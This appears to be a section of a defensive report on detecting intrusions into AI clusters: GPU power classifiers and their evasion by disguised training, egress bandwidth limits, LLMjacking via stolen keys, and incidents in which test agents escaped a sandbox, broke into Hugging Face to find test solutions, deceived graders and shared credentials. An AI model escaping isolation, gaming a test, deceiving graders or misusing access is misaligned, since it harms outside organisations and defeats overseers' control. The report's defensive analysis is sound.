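They recorded 930 ordinary traces from 17 language models and 25 other workloads. A random forest distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data. Training was recognizable mainly by a brief dip in the GPU's power when the program updates the weights. Slower equipment may be enough, because accuracy hardly changed when they kept only one sample in 256, or about 39,000 a second.

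A further 680 traces came from disguised training. When the classifier had been trained on the other disguises but not the one being tested, it detected at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the four disguises and between 48% and 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for the power dip raised the fourth to 98% or more. Gargiulo and Kulp compare their results with the 98.2% they say Rahman and Tajdari averaged against unfamiliar disguises, but that number is the earlier study's overall accuracy. Its average against unfamiliar disguises was 92.2%.

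A modified NVML can't falsify the probe's readings, but the probe needs physical access to each card, so the cluster priced at the start would need 2,048 of them. All the traces come from a single card, so nobody knows yet how well the classifier would work on another. The probe also registers only changes in the current, not its steady level, so it could recognise a workload's pattern but couldn't measure a GPU's 450 unreported watts. An operator would still need an ordinary power meter for that.

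Like the other classifier, this one is designed to detect training. Gargiulo and Kulp cite an earlier system, MagTracer, designed to detect mining on hijacked GPUs through their magnetic fields, which suggests that physical sensors could be used against miners too.

Their disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. If hiding a miner from a probe slowed mining by a similar amount, many gangs would presumably look for an easier victim. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, a forum post about classifiers of this kind, objects that such a penalty doesn't deter people with motives other than money, because they "can pay and they can wait". An intelligence service using a stolen cluster might accept a job that takes three times as long if that kept it from being noticed.

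## Detection from outbound traffic and billing, and the damage done before it

GPU measurements won't reveal a thief who copies keys or model weights, but the copies have to leave the cluster, usually through routers and switches that the hacked machine doesn't control. If the thief then uses a stolen key to access a language model, the provider counts the requests and bills the victim. The traffic and billing records are both kept outside the hacked machine, though someone may read them too late.

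### What the edge of a cluster can record

Suppose the chemist's training job needs a software library from the internet. The worker first sends the name of the library's website to a DNS server, which returns the site's numerical address. The worker then connects to that address through the cluster's gateway and downloads the library.

An operator can set the gateway to refuse connections to any destination not on an approved list. Refused connections are useful evidence, because a miner that can't reach its mining service will probably keep retrying. The list is less useful when intruders use popular sites. The ShadowRay 2.0 attackers kept their programs on GitLab and GitHub, which many research clusters have to allow.

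The DNS log shows which machine looked up which name, and when. A lookup of a known mining service justifies an investigation, regardless of the job's name. Programs that connect directly to an IP address don't appear in this log, but an operator can look for connections with no lookup before them. PoeLLM probably left that pattern, since it derived its control server's address from a poem on GitHub.

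A flow record is like a line on an itemised phone bill. It gives the two addresses, the times and the number of bytes sent each way, but not the contents. It can reveal a large upload, or the small connection that a miner keeps open for days. To save effort, some routers examine only one packet (a small unit of network data) in 1,000. This is enough to measure a terabyte, which fills hundreds of millions of packets. But a stolen key might fit into ten, and the router has about a 1% chance of examining at least one of them.

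Encryption hides the contents of most of this traffic. Operators can still see the addresses, times and volumes, and often the name of the site. They can't easily distinguish two customers of the same storage company, so if a thief rents space from the university's backup provider, the theft may look like a backup. A gateway can decrypt the traffic to inspect it, but this slows large transfers, and some programs won't connect through it.

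### Where the traffic is predictable

Outbound traffic from a training cluster should be more predictable than traffic from an office, because nobody uses the cluster's machines for email or video calls. The machines exchange enormous amounts of data with one another and with shared storage, but that traffic stays inside the cluster. During a long training run, some machines may need no outside connections, so even one could justify an alert.

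A university cluster's traffic is less predictable. Researchers download datasets from sites nobody there has used before, but these transfers are almost entirely inbound, so they barely count towards a limit on outgoing data. Package installs are a bigger problem. The tampered versions of LiteLLM came from the site where Python programmers normally get their packages, so a list of allowed destinations would not have blocked them. The same list might have stopped the stolen keys from leaving, if the server that collected them wasn't on it.

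Copies of half-trained models are the hardest case because they contain the weights, so sending one to a second data centre looks much like stealing it. A laboratory that copies one terabyte a day needs an average of 93 megabits per second for these transfers alone. It could allow them to one destination at set hours and impose a much lower limit on all other outbound traffic. It would then need to monitor the permitted transfers closely, which is difficult at sites where large transfers bypass the firewall.

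### What an extra day costs

How much damage early discovery prevents depends on the intruder's aim. Mining costs the owner about the same each day, so discovering the miner after seven days instead of 14 halves the loss. At the rental prices quoted earlier, mining on eight GPUs costs $960 to $2,304 a day. If the owner bought the GPUs and they would otherwise have been idle, the loss is mostly electricity.

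The damage from espionage also grows over time, but less evenly, because a spy may copy years of old research on the first day and after that only what the researchers have written since.

Stolen credentials can cause damage as soon as someone uses them, even if the thief has already left the cluster. Railway removed its intruder in about a day. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* reports that the intruder had decrypted stored settings from as many as 100,000 customer workspaces and searched them for variables whose names matched AI providers' keys. Railway itself estimates that the stolen keys were used to run up the US$740,000 in charges. Amazon and Google have begun refunds, but OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, is enforcing its no-refund policy. Railway has promised to cover what the providers don't refund.

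Removing an intruder doesn't disable the keys he copied. According to Infobae, Fireworks AI warns its customers that deleting a key from a hosting platform doesn't cancel it either. They have to revoke it with the company that issued it.

When intruders steal model weights, the damage comes mostly at the end of the transfer, because half a model is probably worth little to a thief. Defenders therefore have until the transfer finishes to detect and stop it.

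### Nine days for a terabyte

The transfer time is the file's size divided by the bandwidth. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Sending it takes about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second and about nine days at ten megabits per second.

The last column of the table uses the earlier model in which the defenders have a 5% chance of discovering an intruder each day.

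| Bandwidth | Time to send 1 TB | Chance that the thief finishes undiscovered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | Almost 100% |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 99.5% |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 95% |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 62% |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 1% |

With a limit of ten megabits per second, the transfer takes nine days, and a thief who faces a 5% daily chance of discovery still succeeds more often than not. Raising the daily chance to 20% would cut the thief's chance of success to about 13%. That is a realistic aim, because a machine that uploads at the maximum permitted rate for nine days ought to be conspicuous. Without a limit, better detection hardly helps, because the transfer takes only 13 minutes. Even a 50% daily chance of discovery would stop fewer than one in 100 such transfers.

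The limit has to apply to the whole cluster. If each of 100 workers could send ten megabits per second, together they could send a terabyte in 2.2 hours. Developers also often store models compressed to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality. Even if the whole cluster were limited to ten megabits per second, a thief who settled for such a copy would need only 2.3 days. The operator should therefore base the limit on the smallest copy worth stealing.

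An inference cluster has to send answers to customers, but text needs little bandwidth. At one byte per character, ten megabits per second can carry 500 characters a second to each of 2,500 customers, not counting the data added by formatting and encryption. Images and video would need far more.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues published by the research institute RAND, recommends that AI companies keep all copies of their model weights on a small number of monitored systems. To protect the weights from the most capable states, it also recommends physical limits on the bandwidth between the networks that hold them and the outside world. An intruder with administrator rights might be able to change a software limit, but not the capacity of a cable. Both recommendations are voluntary.

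Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced such limits in May 2025 as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of security and usage safeguards. Its announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, describes them as "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". The company expected to lower the limits until "exfiltrating model weights before being detected is very difficult", even for someone who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. The announcement doesn't give the bandwidth, so outsiders can't place Anthropic in the table. The accompanying report describes the security measures as protection against non-state attackers, a less demanding goal than that of RAND's physical limits.

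The current strength of the limits is unclear. Anthropic updated its safety policy to version 3.1 in April 2026, but the two changes it announced were minor clarifications. In the forum discussion *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, Habryka questioned whether the measures work in data centres that other companies own. A reply on Anthropic's behalf said that the ASL-3 protections extend to all its cloud environments. Habryka then asked whether they would hold if senior executives at Google, Microsoft or Amazon supported an attempt to take the weights. A bandwidth limit would give little protection in that case, because those companies control the equipment that enforces it.

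### When the bill is the sensor

In LLMjacking, the thief can send requests to the model provider from anywhere without going through the victim's cluster. The victim's only evidence may therefore be the provider's usage records and the bill.

Google's threat-intelligence group and Mandiant published *The Rise of LLMJacking* on 2 November 2026, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. The thief in their report who made over 500,000 calls in less than eight hours was supplying Jet Night, which resells model access for about $60 a month. The calls cost nearly a million dollars, which is almost $2 a call, or about $125,000 an hour. Help Net Security adds that Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims discovered the thefts and revoked their keys.

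Some sellers of stolen accounts promise a free replacement if the provider blocks one, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times article. Quick detection therefore limits the victim's loss, but the buyer can move on to another victim's account.

Wiz's findings come from platforms where developers build and host AI applications. On 30 October, Wiz listed nine platforms that had reported security incidents that month. Tom's Hardware says the post was titled "Black October". Infobae counted 14 platforms by early November, including NVIDIA Brev, and iTnews later counted 15. According to the public reports, intruders searched for environment variables, the settings where customers store passwords and keys. Wiz found no flaw common to all the incidents and too little evidence to blame a single group.

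One of these break-ins exposed the two keys described earlier, which thieves tested within 30 minutes but didn't use heavily until days later. They tested each key with a single request from a home internet address, from which they tried several organisations' keys at once. They later used the first key heavily on Amazon's Bedrock service, where about 90% of the 800,000 calls succeeded. The second key, which had restrictions on its use, reappeared with what looked like a resale group. The group made about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, and more than a million succeeded.

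Wiz estimated that the two cases together cost over $100,000 at list prices. That is about six cents for each of the roughly 1.7 million successful calls, compared with almost $2 per call in the Jet Night case. A call can be a short question or a long document sent to an expensive model, so an alert that counts calls could misjudge the cost by a factor of 30. Counting tokens, the fragments of text that providers charge for, would be more accurate, as long as the alert also accounts for each model's price.

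Thieves also look for servers that people have left open. Cohen and Fogel, who work for Pillar, a company that sells protection for AI systems, recorded 35,000 attack sessions on their honeypots, an average of 972 a day. Attempts to test the servers typically came two to eight hours after public scanning activity, so if an owner exposes a server by mistake in the morning, thieves may be testing it by the afternoon. Because honeypots are decoys, these counts measure the thieves' interest, not the number of victims.

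### Small tests and late totals

Suppose a company normally spends $1,000 a day on model requests and sets an alert at $1,500. Before the heavy use began, Wiz's first thief made at most 120 calls a day, which would cost about $7 even at six cents each. An alert set low enough to catch an extra $7 would also go off on most ordinary days. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig similarly says in IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* that moderate use may go unnoticed, while two billion tokens a day could appear as a spike.

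A daily total would reveal the heavy use too late. If the eight-hour Jet Night theft had run from 1 a.m. to 9 a.m., a total compiled at midnight would have reached the victim 15 hours after the last call. Usage reports can also arrive late, so the bill may keep growing after the owner disables the key.

The next table shows how much each kind of misuse costs while the victim waits for the figures, assuming a constant rate.

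| Misuse | 5-minute delay | 1-hour delay | 24-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining on eight GPUs at $12 an hour each | $8 | $96 | $2,304 |
| The theft of METR's credits, on average | $99 | $1,190 | $28,600 |
| The Jet Night case | $10,400 | $125,000 | Nearly $1 million, the whole loss |

A day's delay makes little difference with mining, but in the Jet Night case it would have meant losing everything.

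An alert also achieves nothing until someone acts on it. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, reports on three developers in Mexico who say their bill, normally $180 a month, reached $82,000 in 48 hours. One of them argued that providers should automatically stop or verify such charges. But a provider would then cut off a small company on the day its product became popular. A spending limit the customer chose in advance avoids most of this problem, because customers know how large a surge they can afford.

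Spending limits don't always hold. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000 bill despite $7 budget* describes an attacker who made 60,000 requests and overran a $1,400 cap. A cap that relies on delayed usage figures can't stop spending that hasn't been reported yet. A limit on how fast a key can be used works more like a bandwidth limit, because it restricts the rate of loss. If the limit is $100 an hour, a thief who goes unnoticed for a day can spend at most $2,400.

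### Three weeks without a bill

A thief used METR's API key for three weeks in spring 2026, consuming $600,000 worth of credits. METR received no bill that could have revealed the theft, because the model's developer had provided the credits for free. METR (2026) explains that its staff were used to large volumes of tokens and to odd error messages, many of them spurious, from tests of unreleased models. According to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, METR's internal dashboard didn't show all users the data on requests rejected for exceeding the rate limit, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on its keys.

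The theft averaged $28,600 a day, which would have alarmed most organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible.

Few companies use models as irregularly as METR, but many don't yet know what their normal use looks like. According to LB.ua, John Hultquist of Google's threat-intelligence group said this is the best time for hackers to slip into corporate accounts and servers, because businesses are only beginning to work out how much AI they will use. Until they know, alerts based on past spending will be unreliable. A company that doubles its use every quarter also has to keep raising its alert threshold, which lets a thief use more without being detected.

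### Signs that come before the bill

Records of changes to a cloud account can reveal LLMjacking before it costs much. In several cases that Mandiant investigated, the victim's AI services were off until the intruders turned them on. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) had already reported attempts to do this. A company that doesn't use a service can set an alert for its activation, and false alarms should be rare.

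CrowdStrike, another security company, describes an intruder who at first couldn't reach the models (Business Standard, 2026). The intruder obtained temporary credentials and wider permissions, completed the access requirements in the account's administrative console, and then sent nearly 200,000 requests in an initial two-minute burst. An analyst would have had little chance of stopping the burst, but might have noticed the change in permissions.

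Intruders may also have to request GPUs before they can use them. @IT's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes a Mandiant case in which the intruder requested a higher GPU quota from Google Cloud and then ran several large machines at the victim's expense. Researchers request more GPUs too, but so few do that an administrator could check with each of them.

Someone who watches accounts one at a time may still miss theft spread across many accounts. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, one thief kept creating and deleting service accounts to get around rate limits, and checked the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing. An alert on the organisation's total use would cover all of these accounts, and the rapid creation of new ones is suspicious before any bill arrives.

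The test request may be the best chance to detect an intruder, because it can come days before the heavy use. If only one server is supposed to use a key, a single call from a home internet address is enough for an alert, however little the call costs. This works only if the provider records where each request came from and makes that record available quickly. It works less well for keys on researchers' laptops, which connect from many places. For people who run their own model servers, Cohen and Fogel also suggest an alert when somebody tries a placeholder key of the kind found in programming examples, though a developer who forgets to replace the placeholder would set it off too.

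A company could also store a decoy key among its real ones on a hosting platform. Because the thieves in Wiz's cases tested keys so soon, a decoy in the same batch might have warned its owner about four days before the first burst and seven days before the second. The owner could then have revoked the real keys while the loss was still a few cents.

These checks on model accounts don't help when intruders run their own model on a victim's hardware. Techzine reports that a group Google links to China does this with freely available models to avoid monitoring by commercial providers. On rented machines, the extra GPU hours still appear on the bill. On a cluster the victim owns, the only extra charge is for electricity, so the owner is more likely to find the model through job records or the rack's power readings.

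## Intrusions carried out by AI agents

In July 2026, language-model agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. The agents ran commands through the weekend without instructions from a person. On the busiest day, investigators counted an average of one action every 11 seconds. At that speed, an agent that goes undetected for two days can do far more than a human intruder could in the same time.

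In most of the earlier cases, outsiders broke into an AI system. Here, the agents left OpenAI's research cluster and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI had to detect its own programs going beyond their task rather than an outside intruder.

### How the agents got into Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's incident report, they ran with reduced safeguards in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. They got past its controls and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's view that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat, and OpenAI likewise found that the agents were looking for the solutions instead of taking the test as intended. The agents weren't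 after money, so defenders couldn't expect cryptocurrency mining on the GPUs or a large bill.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset ran code on a worker, one of the company's machines that process datasets uploaded by users. The agents then took control of the machine, collected credentials and spread to several clusters. OpenAI found that they had run code on 41 workers, gained administrator-level access to one connected cluster and copied four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test.

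Published accounts date the start of the attack to either 9 July or 11 July. Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, begins at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, when the agents had reached only a third party's sandbox. On 10 July the agents tried out 14 users' leaked credentials, which is better treated as a separate intrusion into those users' accounts. They first got data out of Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when a worker returned its own settings, so Hugging Face's dwell time starts on that date.

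Accounts of the earlier stage differ on the time of the first command with full rights on an outside sandbox. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI gives 11:34. The two companies may have reconstructed different agents' sessions.

The next table follows the intrusion from 04:38 on 11 July. The last row comes from Hugging Face's timeline and the others from OpenAI's report.

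| Time since first access | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| 26 minutes | Shared Hugging Face's credentials with other agents |
| 11.5 hours | Ran their first command on a worker |
| 15.7 hours | Took a key to the company's private network |
| Within 24.5 hours | Gained administrator or host-level access in several clusters |
| 36.8 hours | Copied a 731-megabyte private dataset to OpenAI's environment |
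| 44.2 hours | Downloaded source code |
| 57.6 hours | Performed the last action that Hugging Face recovered |

### How long Hugging Face took to notice

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on Thursday 16 July and wrote that it had detected it "earlier this week". Dubach reports that the company cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July. If staff discovered the intrusion that Monday, and the last recovered action marks the end of the access, the dwell time was between 43 and 58 hours. It was shorter if someone had already understood the alerts on Sunday.

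The agents moved through the clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The change suggests that part of the delay came after the alert was raised and before anyone read it.

Each compromised worker also left a regular trace, because a script on it checked a dataset on Hugging Face's own public site for new commands every five seconds. A list of approved destinations would probably have allowed these requests, but few ordinary programs would request the same small file that often.

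### How long OpenAI took to recognise its own agents

On 20 July OpenAI realised that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. This was nine days after the agents first got in and four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference to explain how the company learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. While investigating misbehaving agents, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the intruder had used them. OpenAI had found the agents through its own monitoring, but it needed Hugging Face's help to connect them to the attack.

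OpenAI had several earlier warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. The table lists these and the alert that finally led to a shutdown. The software store in the table is a service that agents could fetch program packages from.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents were leaving each other messages in the software store and reaching the internet without permission | The messages continued |
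| 27 June | Agents were scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | The store had crashed, and someone had created an unauthorised administrator account | Staff took the store offline and repaired it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Agents were making unusual requests involving identities and permissions | Staff began stopping the test five and a half hours later |

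On 27 June the responders correctly traced the scan to ExploitGym. They may have let it continue because a test of hacking skill is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking. The agents had gained administrator rights in the store on the evening of 26 June. The dwell time for that intrusion is about a day if the responders' finding counts as discovery, or about nine days if it runs until staff found the unauthorised account.

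It is also unclear what counts as one intruder. A single agent exists only for the length of its test run, but it can leave notes and credentials for others. In an independent review of the agents' behaviour, METR counted about 1,200 that exchanged messages, of which about 700 joined the attack. Counting each agent separately would turn one intrusion of about two days into hundreds of shorter ones. Counting the whole group as one intruder is more useful to a defender, because each new agent could continue where an earlier one had stopped. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator rights in OpenAI's store.

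OpenAI has since deployed a monitor that reads the text its models write while reasoning. The company claims that the monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. A past incident is easier to catch than a future one because the designers know what to look for. The monitor would also need a low false-alarm rate in tests where agents are supposed to attack software. Only the company that runs the agents can read their reasoning, so Hugging Face could not have used it to detect the intrusion.

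### Language models that sort alerts and rebuild timelines

Hugging Face gives its security alerts to a language model, which separates likely attacks from everyday noise. Unlike a fixed rule, which matches one pattern, a language model can use other records to assess whether an alert has an innocent explanation. The company says a combination of several such signals revealed the intrusion.

Suppose a language model screens the alarms in the imagined cluster with 100 false alarms a day. It dismisses 95% of the false alarms, but also 10% of the alarms about real intruders. Staff would then have five false alarms a day to check, which takes about 25 minutes, and would still catch 89% of malicious jobs. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't give these rates, so we don't know how close its system comes to this.

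An intruder may also try to influence the model, since some of the text in security logs comes from the intruder's own commands and files. OpenAI found that its agents sometimes printed misleading output to deceive the software that graded the test, but the attempts it observed did not alter the logs that its graders and monitors used. Still, whether a person sees an alert should not depend only on a language model that can dismiss it.

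After the discovery, Hugging Face used language models to work out what the agents had done. Its staff had recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside sandbox while stopping the intrusion. They matched these logs with the company's own records, and a model deciphered most of the encrypted commands. This produced a timeline of about 17,600 actions in 6,280 groups. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days.

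The number of recovered actions is a minimum, and recovering them depended on those outside logs. According to the daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 4,914 of the actions (28%) took place on 9 and 10 July. Hugging Face could hardly have reconstructed these from its own systems, because the agents had not yet entered those systems.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models that run on their providers' servers. This required sending the models large numbers of real attack commands and malicious files. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, so no stolen credentials left the company during the analysis.

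Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a self-hosted model before they need one, but doesn't conclude that providers should drop their safeguards. The owner of an AI cluster already has suitable hardware for such a model, but should run it on machines the intruder hasn't reached.

### Breaches that came to light in an audit

Anthropic took longer to find similar breaches by its own models. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that the models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. It discovered the breaches in July, when it audited the records of 141,006 test runs. The earliest had therefore gone undetected for between 62 and 120 days.

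Like OpenAI's nine days, this is how long the source of the attack took to notice it. The three organisations may have noticed earlier or later. Nobody had searched the records for this kind of behaviour, so the agents' speed had little to do with the delay.

Searching the runs for breaches takes a lot of work. Even if ten of the roughly 140,000 runs had led to a breach, a search that wrongly flagged 1% of the others would leave people about 1,400 harmless runs to read. The audit was possible only because the records still existed. If Anthropic had deleted them after 60 days, the April runs would have been gone by July.

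### Does a median in days still matter?

If agents can do in hours what takes people weeks, they may finish the damage long before a typical victim notices. Mandiant's 14-day median would then measure only how long victims take to discover a loss they can no longer prevent. On this view, detection would help only if it came within minutes, so cutting the median to seven days would make no difference.

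The argument depends on damage coming early. Some of the damage at Hugging Face did come early, as the agents were sharing stolen credentials after 26 minutes. But they ran no commands on a worker for the first 11 hours and didn't download the source code until the third calendar day. Discovering them on the first evening, about 15 hours after entry, would have been too late to stop the credentials from being shared but in time to prevent the source code download.

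Other agents may be faster. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* relays a May 2026 case in which Sysdig observed an intrusion apparently led by an AI agent. The intruder copied a database less than an hour after breaking into a public notebook server. The account is second-hand and Sysdig sells security software, but if the account is accurate, detecting the intruder after two hours would have been too late to prevent the copying.

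Some kinds of damage happen no faster when the intruder is an AI agent. A bandwidth limit slows an agent's transfer of model weights as much as a person's, and a cryptocurrency miner costs the owner the same each day no matter who installed it. Detecting these intrusions a week sooner still prevents a lot of damage.

Agents might also be easier to notice because they do so much. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, and failed requests often leave records. In early July, OpenAI's agents made so many requests that they crashed the software store. They also left traces at Hugging Face. In *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media, a security company says it found 544 objects that the agents had left in two public repositories within nine hours, including their tools and stolen files.

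All this activity was not discovered quickly. The agents were also careful in some respects. According to a Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune, whenever they tested a destructive command on the company's cloud account, they used a setting that only simulates the result. A defender waiting for something to break would have noticed nothing, though the requests may have been recorded in the cloud logs.

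Suppose each action has a 0.1% chance of causing an alert that someone eventually investigates. Half of all intruders would then cause one within 693 actions. An agent would take just over two hours to perform that many at 320 an hour, the agents' average on 11 July, while a person performing 20 an hour would need about 35 hours. The agent would therefore cause an alert sooner than the person, but after just as many actions.

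The agent and the person differ in how much they do after the alert. If staff take eight hours to act on it, the agent performs another 2,560 actions and the person 160. A faster intruder therefore does a larger share of its damage between the alert and the response.

Defenders can automate too, and they don't need entirely new methods. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attack's steps were familiar, though its speed and autonomy were new. Elastic claims that its existing behavioural rules watch for the kinds of behaviour involved. But Elastic sells those rules and published the claim after the attack, so the claim is weak evidence that the rules would have produced a timely alert among all the others.

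So far, automation has helped intruders more than defenders. OpenAI's agents ran with reduced safeguards, while Hugging Face lost time because of the safeguards on commercial models. Hugging Face's most impressive use of language models was to reconstruct the intrusion in hours. Because this came after the discovery, it could shorten the containment time by showing which credentials to replace, but not the dwell time.

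A fast alert achieves little if the response is slow. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, but responders only began stopping the test at 17:37, five and a half hours later. Within the first three hours, the agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the cloud storage where OpenAI kept them. Within four hours, they had full control of one of the underlying machines. OpenAI could have prevented both by stopping the test within two hours.

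OpenAI is now building a system that automatically ends a test if the staff it alerts don't respond within a short time. Automatic stopping is easier to justify for tests than for other work, because a test stopped by mistake can run again the next day. If other work were stopped by mistake, the chemist might lose hours of training, and a company that serves customers would go offline.

The argument about machine speed is therefore strongest for stolen credentials and small, valuable files, and weak for mining and large transfers. Where it applies, victims need to report the time to detection in hours and the stage the intruder had reached. Mandiant's shortest band, one week or less, would include Hugging Face's two days, by which time the agents had downloaded its source code. It would also include a victim that stopped them after ten hours, before they had run any commands on a worker.
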